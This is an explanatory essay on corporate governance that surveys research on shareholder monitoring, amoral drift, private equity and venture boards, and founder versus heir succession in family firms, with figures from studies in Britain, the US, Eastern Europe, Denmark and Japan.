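The owner would like to promise not to interfere, but once the product exists she gains by breaking that promise. Having many small shareholders makes the promise believable, because none of them has much reason to monitor the managers. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Large Shareholders, Monitoring and the Value of the Firm*, describes ownership structure as a way to commit shareholders to leaving managers some authority. The published version adds that close monitoring may conflict with paying managers for performance.

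The theory gives a reason to limit oversight but not to abandon it. If the owner in the example were known to overrule the manager one time in four, the manager would still expect about $1.1 million from the search and would go ahead. The company would then do slightly better than with an owner who never interfered. In both versions of the paper, the best arrangement balances what owners gain from oversight against what they lose when managers show less initiative.

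A last line of defence also calls for an owner who steps in only when managers and the board have both failed at something serious, which gives ordinary managers little to fear. But an owner who stays that distant may not hear of the failure. Tight control, on the other hand, can discourage work on safety. A plant manager who expects the owner to cancel any repair that does not pay for itself has little reason to look for faulty valves.

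### Whether shareholders own the company

In *Corporate Governance* (1996), the British professors Kay and Silberston reject the idea that managers are shareholders' agents. They start from eleven features of ownership that the legal theorist A. M. Honoré listed in 1961. All eleven apply to the owner of an umbrella. She may hold, use, lend or sell it and keep the proceeds, but she must not hurt anyone with it.

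Shareholders in BT, the British telephone company, clearly have only two of the eleven features of ownership. Their rights have no time limit, and they have residual control, meaning that rights return to them when other people's claims expire. They partly have three more, through some say in management and some claim to income and capital. They lack the other six. For example, they cannot enter a BT telephone exchange, and they have no duty to stop the company from doing harm. By Kay and Silberston's count, BT's directors fully have five of the features, so they have a better claim to be its owners. Kay and Silberston conclude that nobody owns BT, just as nobody owns the River Thames.

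They also doubt that shareholders have the incentive or the ability to monitor managers. They compare company elections with those of communist Eastern Europe, where voters had no real alternative and re-elected the same leaders by huge majorities. In their view, directors should act as trustees of the company's assets, which include the skills of its staff and the trust of its suppliers, and should balance the claims of different groups, including future employees and customers. Trustees of the National Gallery, for example, would misunderstand their job if they turned the building into a shop and restaurant because that would earn more.

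Kay and Silberston would rather have managers who do not take orders from any owner, because they think this would make companies more trustworthy. Patients prefer a doctor who cares about them to one who is honest only out of self-interest, since the latter may stop being honest when it is no longer useful. Similarly, people hesitate to depend on a company if its managers must settle every unforeseen question in the shareholders' favour. Reeb, by contrast, hopes that a family will keep its company's promises because breaking them would hurt the family.

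Edmans and Holderness use a different test of ownership: whether the same people make the decisions and bear the financial consequences, and whether they can sell to someone else. By this test, a company is private property much like a house, because shareholders elect the directors, receive whatever profit is left and can sell their shares. A homeowner also delegates a decision when she hires a roofer, and she can dismiss him. Edmans and Holderness accept that their argument fails if every shareholder has only a tiny stake, but they argue that almost no listed company is like that.

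Shareholders have also become more active since Kay and Silberston wrote. Katelouzou, in *Reflections on the Nature of the Public Corporation*, points out that institutions now hold most shares and often support hedge funds that campaign for changes at companies. Most studies find that share prices rise on average when these funds get involved. These gains are evidence that shareholders can influence managers, but they do not show that anyone else benefits.

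Who can correct a failing board depends more on votes than on what "own" means. Someone with 60% of BT's votes could replace its directors even if she had none of the other rights in Honoré's account of ownership. Kay and Silberston's criticism fits best where shareholders are scattered and the board in effect picks its own successors. They acknowledge that under their alternative, managers who answer to many groups may answer to none. Britain's nationalised industries had several goals, and their managers could hide their failure to meet any of them. The alternative also still needs someone with the power to remove trustees who fail.

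### Amoral drift

Shareholders could also stay in charge and ask for something besides money. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) proposes this in reply to the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that managers should generally make as much money as they can for the owners within the law and ethical custom. Friedman's view was that shareholders who care about a cause can give their own money to it.

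Hart and Zingales accept that a dollar given to charity does as much good from a shareholder as from the company. They argue that this reasoning fails when the same activity produces both the profit and the harm. Walmart, for example, sold high-capacity ammunition magazines of a kind used in mass killings. If its shareholders object to mass killings, paying them the profits to spend on gun control may achieve less than not selling the magazines.

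In their main example, a clean company earns $100 and causes no pollution, while a dirty one earns $150 and causes $60 of damage to other people. The clean company is better for society, by $100 to $90. Let λ be the weight, from 0 to 1, that a shareholder gives to harm suffered by others. She votes for the clean company if

λ > (150 − 100) / 60

or about 0.83. The size of her stake drops out, because Hart and Zingales assume that she feels responsible for the same fraction of the damage as she owns of the company.

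Even if every shareholder would vote for the clean company, a takeover could make it dirty. Suppose the company has 100 shares worth $1 each. A bidder who cares only about money offers $1.20 a share and announces that if he gets control, he will force out the remaining shareholders at $1.10. If the bid fails, a shareholder who sold for $1.20 can buy back in at $1. If it succeeds, she has received $1.20 instead of $1.10. She does better by selling either way, and since her few shares will almost certainly not decide the result, she does not feel responsible for it. The bidder profits because he pays at most $120 for a company that will earn $150.

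No one has a financial reason to do the reverse. A buyer who wanted to clean up the dirty company would have to pay at least $150 for something that would then earn $100. As a result, listed companies tend to put less and less weight on the harm they cause, which Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift". This drift depends on people feeling responsible only for outcomes they decide. Shareholders who asked what would happen if everyone acted as they did would refuse to sell.

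Hart and Zingales think takeovers now cause less drift than they once did. Delaware courts have made it hard to offer a much lower price to shareholders who hold out, and a defence called a poison pill in effect forces a bidder to win a shareholder vote first. But drift can continue without a bidder if directors and fund managers believe, wrongly in the pair's view, that the law requires them to maximise the share price. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that the pressure at AI developers may come more from staff and business partners with a stake in the profits than from ordinary shareholders.

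Founders can resist by keeping shares with extra votes, writing a purpose into the charter or giving a large block of shares to a foundation. Hart and Zingales doubt that courts could do much to enforce a written purpose, and prefer to let shareholders vote on broad policy questions. Shareholders can vote to clean up a dirty company as easily as to make a clean one dirty. But US rules have often kept such questions off the ballot. In 1951, a federal court let the bus company Greyhound exclude a shareholder's proposal to desegregate its buses. *The New Corporate Governance*, a later paper by Hart and Zingales, describes a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, sometimes for changes that may lower a company's market value. Such pressure is hard to explain if investors want only money.

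Under the proposal, managers could present their private interests as ethics. Hart and Zingales accept that shareholders may disagree so much about values that profit is the only workable goal. A company that chooses the clean option may also lose its customers to a dirtier rival, so that the harm happens anyway.

Still, shareholders would need only modest concern for others to protect the public from very large harms. In the trillion-dollar example, the precaution costs the owners $20 billion a year more than it saves them, and spares everyone else an expected $190 billion. By Hart and Zingales's formula, a shareholder would vote for it if she gave other people's losses about 11% of the weight she gave her own. But someone would first have to tell her about the risk and let her vote on the precaution, and a founder with most of the votes could still reject it.

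## Private equity: whether its owners monitor managers better

Private equity offers a way to test whether large owners correct managers' mistakes. A buyout fund takes control of a company whose previous owners may have been scattered or passive, so if large owners do correct mistakes, companies should tend to run better after a fund buys them. There is good evidence that buyout funds oversee managers more closely than the boards of listed companies do, and fairly good evidence that companies benefit from this. The evidence is much weaker on dangers that may not appear until the fund has sold the company.

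### How a buyout fund governs

A buyout fund is usually a partnership in which pension funds and other institutions supply most of the money and a private equity firm invests it for them. According to a review of the research by Strömberg and Thomann (2026), *Private Equity Ownership and Firm Performance*, the firm's partners typically put in 2–5% of the capital themselves, charge a yearly fee of about 2%, and keep a fifth of the profits once the institutions have earned an agreed minimum. The partners therefore have a lot to gain from making a company more valuable. But they are themselves agents of the institutions, and nobody watches them very closely because the institutions have little say after they commit their money.

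A fund owns few enough companies for its partners to spend time on each. A typical board has three people from the private equity firm, one or two managers, and two or three outsiders the firm has picked. The board receives frequent reports on cash and on progress towards agreed targets. Managers also own shares, which pay off mainly when the fund sells the company. Chief executives of large buyout companies own 5.5% on average.

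When a private equity fund borrows to buy a company, the company owes the debt, and lenders have no claim on the fund if the company cannot pay. Jensen expected that having to repay the debt would discipline managers. Strömberg and Thomann report that private equity firms rarely give this as a main reason for borrowing. Borrowing also reduces tax and costs less than the fund's own capital.

Shareholders in listed companies cannot easily copy this. Insider-trading rules discourage investors who want to trade their shares from talking closely with managers, and rules that protect small shareholders limit how much a large shareholder can dictate. But a buyout fund's oversight is expensive. According to Strömberg and Thomann, the partners' fees and profit share cost 5–7% of the invested capital a year, and the institutions want another 2–3% for tying up their money. Before fees and profit share,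 a fund therefore has to earn about 7–10 percentage points a year more than listed shares. Few companies have that much room for improvement, which helps explain why private equity has not replaced other kinds of ownership.

### What directors do differently

Acharya, Kehoe and Reyner (2009), in *Private Equity vs PLC Boards in the U.K*, interviewed 20 chairmen and chief executives who had served on the boards of both large listed British companies and companies owned by private equity. Three-quarters thought the private equity boards clearly added more value, and none thought the listed boards did. The interviewees also scored each kind of board from 1 (poor) to 5 (world class).

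| | Private equity boards | Listed boards |
|---|---|---|
| Overall effectiveness | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Leading strategy | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Managing performance | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Developing managers and successors | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Audit, compliance and risk | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Non-executive directors spent 54 days a year on a company owned by private equity and 19 on a listed one. Almost all the difference came from site visits, phone calls and informal meetings with managers, which took up 35 to 40 days a year at private equity-owned companies and three to five at listed ones. The extra time makes directors less dependent on what managers choose to tell them.

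The study drew on only twenty interviews, and two of its three researchers worked for consultancies. The interviewees described every private equity board as fully aligned, compared with 46% of listed boards, and they may have liked private equity boards partly for that reason. Directors who agree can act quickly, but they may be slow to notice a danger that none of them is paid to worry about.

Witney (2017), in *The corporate governance of private equity-backed companies*, studied the contracts behind such boards, mostly at small and mid-size British companies, and interviewed people who worked with them. At one fast-growing services business, which Witney calls Topbox, the executives wanted to move to offices five miles away at five times the rent. They liked the new offices, and they all drove to work. The fund's director and the outside chairman objected that the move would cost too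 much and that many of the staff would not follow. The executives had three votes to the objectors' two, but after about 45 minutes of argument they agreed to look elsewhere, and later proposed a cheaper site close to the old one. The fund held a majority of the shares, which may explain why the two objectors could prevail without a vote.

This is the kind of small agency cost that Jensen and Meckling described, and the owner's director caught it before the company had spent anything. Witney argues that, besides restraining managers, these arrangements are meant to help the company make better decisions and to protect the investor's own interests, which can differ from the company's. Even in the Topbox case, Witney asks whether the process served the company's long-term value or the interests of a shareholder who planned to sell.

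Control may not be enough to make a board work well. In *Control is not the same as board leadership*, a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Dan Zhou and three colleagues describe their study of 1,065 British buyouts completed between 2004 and 2018 and followed until 2024. In 39% of them, the company appointed a new chair who had not worked there before and did not represent the fund. These companies were later more profitable relative to their industry and grew faster, especially where managers outnumbered the fund's directors. The researchers found no similar pattern for new outside directors who did not chair the board. Promising companies may simply attract better chairs, but the result fits the idea that even an owner with full control benefits from having someone else lead the board's discussions.

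### When boards dismiss chief executives

Buyout funds often replace the chief executive at the start. In 66 deals that Acharya and colleagues examined, 39% of chief executives lost their jobs before the purchase closed or in the first 100 days. In a study of 192 American buyouts worth more than $1 billion each, 71% of the companies hired a new chief executive under private equity ownership, usually from outside (Gompers, Kaplan and Mukharlyamov, *The Market for CEOs*, 2023).

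In *CEO Turnover in LBOs*, Cornelli and Karakaş found that chief executives left less often after a private equity fund took their listed company private, and that their departures depended less on recent results. They attribute this to directors having inside information, which lets them judge a manager over a longer period, while the board of a listed company has to rely on the latest figures. Frequent dismissals are therefore not a reliable sign of good oversight.

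The best evidence on what such boards know comes from Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist (2012), in *Monitoring Managers*, followed 473 companies in 19 formerly communist countries. The investors were 43 private equity funds in which the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), a public lender, had invested. Twice a year the bank's staff wrote a confidential report on each company, drawing on board notes, accounts, interviews and site visits. The researchers could therefore see what directors thought of a chief executive before the board decided whether to dismiss him. The companies had 665 chief executives over the period and dismissed 181 of them.

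In an average year, a chief executive had about a 7% chance of being dismissed. If directors had called him incompetent the year before, the chance rose by about 31 percentage points. A one-step fall in results on a five-point scale, such as from meeting the budget to missing it, raised the chance by only 8.5 points. Nearly half of the directors' first complaints about a chief executive's competence came after a year in which the company had met or beaten its budget, so their opinions did not just follow the accounts.

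Boards did not tend to dismiss chief executives for bad luck, and honest mistakes did not make dismissal more likely on average. One such mistake, which the directors recorded as serious, was buying protection against a rise in the Polish currency shortly before it fell. The boards' general tolerance of honest mistakes eases the worry that close oversight discourages initiative, because managers have less reason to avoid a reasonable gamble if they expect the board to understand it.

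Cornelli and colleagues then asked whether the dismissals helped. A simple comparison can't settle this, because boards dismiss chief executives when they expect trouble. Companies that did so performed no better afterwards, and perhaps slightly worse, but they might have done worse still if they had kept them. The researchers therefore used changes in the law. During the study, 13 of the countries let boards remove a chief executive, which previously only a shareholders' meeting could do. These changes came at different times and for reasons unrelated to any one company.

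In the five years before such a law, boards removed the chief executive in about 3% of cases a year. The rate jumped to 13% in the year the law took effect and then averaged about 9%. Directors complained about incompetence as often before the law as after it, so they seem to have gained the power to act on an opinion they already held. The researchers found that the dismissals the new laws made possible improved performance a great deal. On one measure, a dismissal nearly doubled a company's chance of success.

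This evidence is more persuasive than a before-and-after comparison, although it depends on the assumption that the laws affected companies mainly through dismissals. Cornelli and colleagues allowed for economic growth and other market reforms. They also found that dismissals did not rise in five countries with weaker laws, which gave boards the power to dismiss managers only if shareholders changed the company's charter.

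### Jobs and productivity

If buyout funds improve management, the companies they buy should also produce more. In *The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts*, Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025) matched American buyouts to confidential census records. Their main results cover about 3,600 companies that funds bought between 1980 and 2011. The researchers compared each company with others of similar size and age in the same industry that no fund ever bought, and followed them for two years.

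Employment fell by 12% relative to the comparison group when funds bought listed companies, and rose by 15% when they bought independent private ones. Most of the rise came from buying other businesses. Excluding acquisitions and sales of units, the rise was about 5%. Across all buyouts, the effect on jobs was close to zero. Davis and colleagues suggest that listed companies with scattered owners had more waste to cut, while private companies needed money and professional management to grow.

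Productivity, measured as revenue per worker, rose by about 11% at the private companies. The estimate for listed companies was 28%, but it was so uncertain that the true figure could be zero or twice as high. If private equity owners monitor managers better, gains should be larger at listed companies, where nobody was watching before. These numbers are consistent with that but don't prove it. Across all buyouts, the estimated gain was about 8%, which could also be due to chance. There was no clear gain when one fund bought a company from another, perhaps because the first fund had already fixed what close oversight could fix.

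Davis and colleagues also found that when a private equity firm quickly increased its number of deals, employment grew less at the companies it bought. One possible reason is that experienced partners had less time for each company, because new partners take time to train.

### Whether oversight causes the gains

Davis and colleagues compared similar companies and allowed for past growth, but funds choose what they buy, and the researchers could not see everything a fund's partners learned while inspecting a target. If the partners are good at spotting companies that are about to improve, some of the gain would have happened without the buyout. Funds also look for companies where their methods will work, so even a gain they caused is weak evidence of what they would do for a company chosen at random.

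A buyout also brings a new owner, new directors, heavy debt, shares for managers and often a new chief executive, all within a few months, so comparing companies before and after cannot separate their effects. The Eastern European study helps because most of its deals were minority investments in start-ups and growing companies. In that study, the power to dismiss the chief executive improved results without a buyout's usual transfer of control.

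High returns are weaker evidence than productivity, since a fund can earn them without improving anything. Strömberg and Thomann break down the value of a fund's shares like this:

shares = (price ÷ profit) × (profit ÷ sales) × sales − debt + cash

Suppose a fund buys a company for $1 billion, ten times its $100 million profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, using $600 million of debt and $400 million of its own money. Three years later the managers have done nothing better and the company is exactly the same, but buyers now pay twelve times profit. The fund sells for $1.2 billion, repays the debt and keeps $600 million, a gain of 50% on its own money. Without the debt, it would have gained 20%.

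Acharya and colleagues cite an analysis of 66 deals in which operating improvements explained more than 70% of the returns above the stock market. But that share includes the extra return from debt magnifying those improvements, and the deals came from leading private equity firms, so the figure can't be generalized to the average fund. Davis and colleagues found that productivity rose much more after buyouts when borrowing was expensive. Funds may work harder to run a company well when they cannot earn their return by borrowing.

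The gains in revenue per worker have another weakness as evidence of good oversight. If a chemical company dismissed its valve inspectors, its measured productivity would rise until a valve failed, because it would have the same revenue and fewer workers.

### Slow and rare risks

In the data Strömberg and Thomann use, half of first private equity owners had sold within six years. That can be long enough to fix problems that a listed company might neglect. One of Acharya and colleagues' interviewees found it much easier to do the right thing when looking three to five years ahead than when trying to meet quarterly targets. The interviewees also thought private equity boards understood operational risks better than listed boards did, though they scored private equity boards lower on audit, compliance and risk as a whole.

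The risk of an accident that may not happen for decades is different. Suppose new valves cost $20 million, last 40 years and prevent an accident that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost the owners $100 million. Ignoring interest, the valves save the owners $1 million a year on average, or $40 million over their life. A fund that sells the company after five years gets only $5 million of this. It will install the new valves only if it expects a buyer to pay at least $15 million more for a company that has them. If it keeps the old valves, there is a 95% chance that the accident won't happen before it sells.

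The outcome therefore depends on what the buyer can see. A buyer who sends engineers to inspect the plant will pay less if the valves are worn, so the fund has a reason to replace them even though it is leaving. But a buyer who looks only at the accounts may reward the fund for neglect. If that buyer pays ten times yearly profit, cutting $1 million a year from inspections adds $10 million to the price.

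GUBERNA, the Belgian institute for company directors, found some direct evidence of this conflict when it interviewed 34 investors, managers and experts for *Private Equity & Corporate Governance* (2015). The interviewees said cooperation between a fund and a company became harder when their interests diverged, for example over investments that might lower the company's value at the time of sale.

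Private equity firms have some reason to care what happens to a company after they sell it, because they have to raise their next fund, borrow from the same banks and sell other companies to buyers who remember the last one. But when harm surfaces decades later, the company may have had three or four owners since, and the fund will usually have paid out its money and dissolved. Selling to another fund does not bring in a more permanent owner either. About a quarter of the companies were still owned by private equity fifteen years after the first buyout.

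These studies measured directors' opinions, dismissals, jobs, productivity and financial success, but none measured whether private equity owners prevent rare disasters. The record on patients, workers and pollution is therefore a more direct test.

### Why venture investors have fewer levers

Young technology companies, including most AI start-ups, usually raise money from venture capital funds. These resemble buyout funds in their legal form and in how they pay their partners. But a buyout fund buys control of an established business, while a venture fund typically buys a minority stake in a young one by paying for new shares. The founder often keeps voting control, appoints the other managers and decides what to tell the investors.

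The Eastern European funds were in a similar position, with a typical stake of about a quarter. Before the law gave boards the power to dismiss chief executives, funds with a majority were significantly more likely than minority investors to remove one they thought incompetent, but afterwards the difference disappeared. A minority investor can therefore oversee a company effectively if the board has the power to act and enough other directors agree. Cornelli and colleagues found 32 chief executives who kept their jobs despite complaints about their competence and did not bankrupt their companies. In 18 of these cases the board lacked the legal power to dismiss them, and in six the fund could not get enough votes on the board.

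Seven chief executives were suspected of enriching themselves at their companies' expense. Boards dismissed two, one bankrupted his company, and one turned out to have done nothing wrong. The other three owned a majority of the shares, so the investors could not dismiss them, though they were among the managers who most needed watching.

GUBERNA found the same limit in Belgium, where nearly all the investors had some say in hiring and firing managers but only those with a majority fully controlled it. Venture investors can partly make up for this lack of control by paying in stages and withholding the next payment if a company disappoints. About a quarter of the Eastern European deals worked this way. The threat is weak, though, when other investors are eager to replace them, because the founder may choose one who will monitor the company less closely.

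A venture fund may also have less reason than a buyout fund to monitor its companies' managers. If it puts $10 million into each of 30 start-ups, it can lose at most $10 million on any one of them, but a single success might bring in $1 billion. Its partners may reasonably spend their time looking for that success instead of auditing the other 29. A buyout fund with $400 million in one company has much more to lose if that company fails.

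Professional investors put large sums into the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with little oversight. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, controlled both the exchange and a trading firm, Alameda Research, which used FTX customers' money. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in November 2022, FTX could not pay them all and went bankrupt. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

FTX's investors had their own money at risk, so they had a motive to prevent the loss of customers' deposits, but they lacked reliable information and the power to replace the chief executive. A buyout fund with a majority stake would normally have had several directors on the board, a say in choosing the finance chief and regular reports on cash, any of which might have exposed the missing deposits. The fund might still have missed them, since a manager willing to falsify records can deceive a majority owner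 too. But it could have demanded to see the bank accounts and dismissed the chief executive if he refused.

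## Family firms and foundation-owned firms that last for generations

A buyout fund plans to sell within a few years, so it may no longer own the company when a slow-building risk causes harm. Some families and foundations have kept the same company for a century. Research finds that family companies do well under their founders but often do worse when a founder's son takes over. This weakens the argument, often made by admirers, that a company's long life proves patient owners govern well. Foundations avoid the problem of weak heirs, but nobody can vote their trustees out.

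### How many firms reach 100 by luck

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 3% chance of failing every year, whatever their owners do. After 100 years about 476 of them will still exist (10,000 × 0.97^100), and after 200 years about 23. These firms survived by luck, not because they were better run. A visitor to the 476 would still hear many stories of prudence and family loyalty. The failed firms may have had just as much of both, but nobody is left to interview. Statisticians call this survivorship bias.

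Governance may still affect survival. Suppose half of the 10,000 firms are well governed and have a 2% chance of failing each year, while the badly governed half have a 4% chance. After a century, about 663 well-governed firms and 84 badly governed ones remain, so the well-governed share has risen from half to almost nine-tenths. But a researcher can detect this rise only by knowing how common good governance was at the start. If nearly every firm founded in 1900 belonged to a family, nearly every survivor will have begun as a family firm, even if family ownership didn't help firms survive.

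Long life is also a poor measure of success. A family can keep a mediocre company going for decades by refusing good offers, while a well-run company can disappear because its owners sold it for an excellent price. *Family Business, Corporate Longevity and Governance* (Canals, 2026) summarises a conference in Madrid where speakers credited the success of family firms to a sense of purpose and a commitment that spans generations. Some also warned that families favour relatives over more capable people. Several speakers ran family businesses themselves, all of which had survived.

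Better studies choose companies without regard to how long they would last, then compare results under different kinds of owners and managers.

### Founders and heirs in large American companies

Anderson and Reeb (2003), in *Founding-Family Ownership and Firm Performance*, expected family firms to do worse than others but found that they did better. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Advantages of Family Ownership*, they studied 403 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US listed companies, from 1992 to 1999, excluding banks and utilities. In 141 of these companies, the founding family still held shares or had a seat on the board, and the average family stake was 18%. After allowing for size, age, industry and risk, an average company's yearly profit was 16.05% of assets with a founding family and 15.05% without one. Investors also valued family firms about 10% more highly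 relative to the cost of replacing their assets, a ratio economists call Tobin's q.

Anderson and Reeb used a statistical method meant to distinguish whether family ownership affects performance or families simply hold on to shares in companies that are doing well. They concluded that ownership did affect performance, though performance also had some effect on ownership. Reeb later argued that families make a company's promises credible, but at the time he gave the simpler explanation that families watch managers closely because much of their wealth is in the company.

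But a "family firm" in this study could be run by its founder or have the founder's great-grandchildren on its board. Villalonga and Amit (2005), in *How do family ownership, control and management affect firm value?*, distinguished founders from their descendants. They followed 508 companies that appeared in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, between 1994 and 2000. In 193 of them, the founder or a relative was an officer or director, or owned at least 5% of the shares.

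| Who held the top jobs | Average Tobin's q |
|---|---|
| Founder as chief executive | 3.12 |
| Founder as chair, hired chief executive | 2.81 |
| Descendant as chair, hired chief executive | 1.81 |
| Descendant as chair and as chief executive | 1.74 |
| No founding family | 1.95 |

After allowing for industry, size, debt and other differences, Villalonga and Amit found that companies with a founder as chief executive had a q about 1.16 higher than companies without a founding family. Family firms run by a descendant had a q 0.23 lower than non-family firms, and those with a hired chief executive had about the same q, so founders accounted for all of family firms' advantage. Companies run by founders' children had a q 0.38 below that of non-family firms, while those run by later generations were no different.

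Survivorship can also explain some of this pattern. A founder who still runs one of the country's 500 largest companies has been extraordinarily successful, and the many founders who failed never made the list. The recovery in the third generation may have a similar cause, because a company that the founder's children ruined is unlikely to be on the list by the time the grandchildren could take over. The figures are good evidence that heirs differ from founders, but weaker evidence that an ordinary founder is a good manager.

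Extra votes reduced the value of a founder's company to other investors. When a founder was chief executive, the average q was 3.42 if the family had no more votes than its shares would normally carry, and 2.44 if special shares or similar arrangements gave it extra votes. The lower figure was still above the average for non-family firms. Reeb later found that outside shareholders earned high returns in family companies with two classes of shares. The two findings are compatible because an investor who buys a share cheaply can earn a high return on it.

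### What the sex of a Danish firstborn reveals

A company might do badly under an heir because the heir is a poor manager, or because families appoint relatives and outsiders in different circumstances. An owner might hand a thriving company to her son but hire a professional to rescue a failing one. The professional would then have more room to improve results, so the son would look worse even if he were just as able.

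Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, found a way round this problem. They collected 5,334 changes of chief executive at Danish companies, most of them private, between 1994 and 2002, and used official population records to identify family ties. A third of the new chief executives were related to the old one by blood or marriage. Operating profit as a share of assets fell by about 1.4 percentage points at companies that chose a relative, compared with those that chose an outsider. But the companies that chose a relative had been smaller and more profitable beforehand, so the comparison was not fair.

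A fair test would have picked the new chief executives at random. The sex of the departing chief executive's first child came close to doing this, because parents could not choose it, yet it affected who got the job. More than 80% of the departing chief executives had their first child before 1980, when few parents could even learn the sex before birth. A relative took over in 39.0% of cases when the first child was a boy and 29.4% when the first child was a girl.

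The researchers then checked that the two groups were otherwise alike. Before the succession, the companies had similar profits, size and age. The departing chief executives had 2.2 children on average in both groups and were equally likely to have divorced. If companies whose departing chief executives had firstborn sons did worse afterwards, the extra family successions were therefore the likely cause.

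They did do worse, by about 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points of profit. That average hides a much larger effect on a few companies. Out of every 100 companies, having a firstborn son changed the outcome in only about ten. If the other 90 were unaffected, those ten must account for the whole difference. An average loss of 0.8 points across 100 companies adds up to 80 points, or about eight for each of the ten. More precisely:

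effect of a family succession = 0.8 ÷ (0.390 − 0.294) ≈ 8 points

The estimates varied with the method, and Bennedsen and colleagues settled on a loss of at least four percentage points, which is large for companies whose profits averaged 6.5% of assets. A separate test of successions after a chief executive's death gave a loss of 3.7 points. In a 2017 article for the Global Network for Advanced Management, one of the researchers compared the main method to flipping a coin to choose between a relative and an outsider.

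In the Danish data, companies with a family chief executive were no less likely to go bankrupt or close, and among the less profitable half they were more likely to. The data therefore give no support to the idea that relatives make up for lower profits by running companies more cautiously and keeping them alive longer. Outside managers also did not do better merely because the family had left. Bennedsen and colleagues found almost the same gap between relatives and outsiders when they looked only at companies where a relative of the old chief executive stayed on the board. A family can therefore keep its influence as an owner and still gain from hiring an outside manager.

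The method measures the effect only in families whose choice of successor depended on whether their first child was a son. Families that would have chosen the ablest child of either sex may do better. The loss was largest in fast-growing industries and those with highly educated workers. It was too small to distinguish from chance in industries where family successions were common.

Finnish research raises two further doubts. *Planning for Family Succession* reports that companies did worse under other relatives than under professionals, but did not seem to do worse under the departing chief executive's own children. In IZA World of Labor's *Planning for succession in family businesses*, the Finnish researchers add that entrepreneurs whose first child is a girl are more likely to have further children. If Danish entrepreneurs did the same, families with a first-born girl and those with a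 first-born boy might differ in more than who took over the company. This is less worrying because the two groups had equal family sizes in the Danish data.

Bad successions also affect how companies are managed day to day. Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, found more poor management where competition was weak and where families handed control to the eldest son. Together, weak competition and family firms explained about half of the long tail of badly managed companies, and up to two-thirds of America's lead over Europe in management quality. French and British families were especially likely to choose the eldest son, which Bloom and Van Reenen attribute partly to old legal traditions and partly to generous inheritance-tax rules for family firms. Tax breaks meant to help family firms last may therefore encourage some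 of them to choose bad successors.

### Japanese families that choose a son

A family that wants to keep control of its company but has no able heir can adopt one. Japanese business families have long adopted adults, usually men in their twenties or older, who take the family's name in return for an inheritance. Of the 80,790 adoptions registered in Japan in 2000, 98% were of adults. Many did not involve a family business, but the practice lets the head of a business replace a disappointing son with a promising manager, who often also marries a daughter.

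The car maker Suzuki is the best-known example in *Adoptive expectations* (Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues, 2013). In 1958 Osamu Matsuda, a 28-year-old bank employee, married a daughter of the Suzuki family, whose head adopted him, and left the bank to join the company. He became its president in 1978, the fourth adopted heir in a row to run it. He later passed over his son in favour of his son-in-law, Hirotaka Ono, whom he thought more capable. Ono died early, and Osamu took charge again at 77.

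Mehrotra and colleagues followed 1,367 Japanese companies that joined the stock market between 1949 and 1970, leaving out banks and other financial firms. They tracked each company from 1962 until 2000 or until it left the market, so the data include companies that later disappeared.

| Who ran the company | Average yearly operating profit, as a share of assets |
|---|---|
| Founder | 7.1% |
| Adopted son or son-in-law | 5.8% |
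| Son by blood | 4.6% |
| Hired manager, with the family still a large shareholder | 3.8% |
| No founding family in charge or among the ten largest shareholders | 4.2% |

After adjusting for age, size, debt and industry, Mehrotra and colleagues found that firms run by adopted sons and sons-in-law did about as well on profits and market value as firms run by their founders. Firms run by sons by blood also did better than companies without a founding family, unlike heir-run firms in Denmark and the United States. They suggest three reasons: families can replace the least able sons with outsiders, the remaining sons work harder to avoid being replaced, and ambitious managers work harder for a chance at the job.

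Blind and Lottanti von Mandach (2015), in *Not a Coincidence*, doubt most of this explanation. They checked seven successors whom Mehrotra and colleagues name and found that none was adopted before he married and four were never adopted. Adoption after a wedding often served to reduce inheritance tax. They think the study is really about arranged marriages, which give a family fewer options because the head needs a daughter, and both she and an unmarried manager must agree to the match. In about half of the successions to outsiders there was no son to replace, so the threat to sons may have been weaker than it seems.

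Blind and Lottanti von Mandach also question the direction of cause and effect. A thriving company attracts better suitors, and the sons of a very rich family may prefer to live on their dividends and leave the work to a brother-in-law. Mehrotra and colleagues tried to settle this by comparing results just before and after each succession, but they used only 425 of 915 successions. The cases they dropped include 117 where the company changed leaders again within seven years, and Blind and Lottanti von Mandach say the paper gives no reason for leaving these out. This could matter because chief executives tend to do worse after several years in the job, so someone who takes over from a long-serving leader has more to fix.

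Any advantage also seems to have faded. Blind and Lottanti von Mandach cite research in which firms run by sons-in-law and adopted heirs earned higher profits than non-family firms only up to 1985. Arranged marriages were becoming rare by then, so families had less chance to choose a son-in-law who could run the firm. This fits the idea that the benefit came from choosing for talent, which Blind and Lottanti von Mandach accept as plausible. The Japanese evidence supports a succession rule that lets a family pass over a weak son, but it is too uncertain to show how much such a rule helps.

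Hired managers did better than relatives in Denmark, but in Japan companies with a hired manager and a family shareholder had the lowest profits of any group. Japanese families may have hired outsiders mainly when a company was in trouble or when they had lost interest in it. The Danish result deserves more weight, because the Japanese figures for hired managers compare different companies without a natural lottery. Hired managers in Japanese family firms also stayed only about six years on average, compared with 18 for heirs of either kind, and an outsider may achieve little if he is only filling in until a relative takes over.

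### Boards that face an owner in the chief executive's chair

Many families never hire an outsider to run the company. One person then owns it, runs it and picks the directors who are supposed to supervise her. They can advise her, but it is not clear that they can stop her from doing anything.

Neckebrouck (2025), in *How strong boards can transform decision-making in owner-managed private firms*, describes research with William Schulze on how much 27,000 British and 7,000 Belgian private companies invested after good and bad results. Companies under a dominant owner-manager tended to cut investment when results disappointed and to keep expanding when results were already good. This optimism was especially common where the company bore the owner's name. Companies with strong boards invested more to catch up after a bad year and held back after a good one. Companies with both a strong board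 and an owner-manager fell between these patterns.

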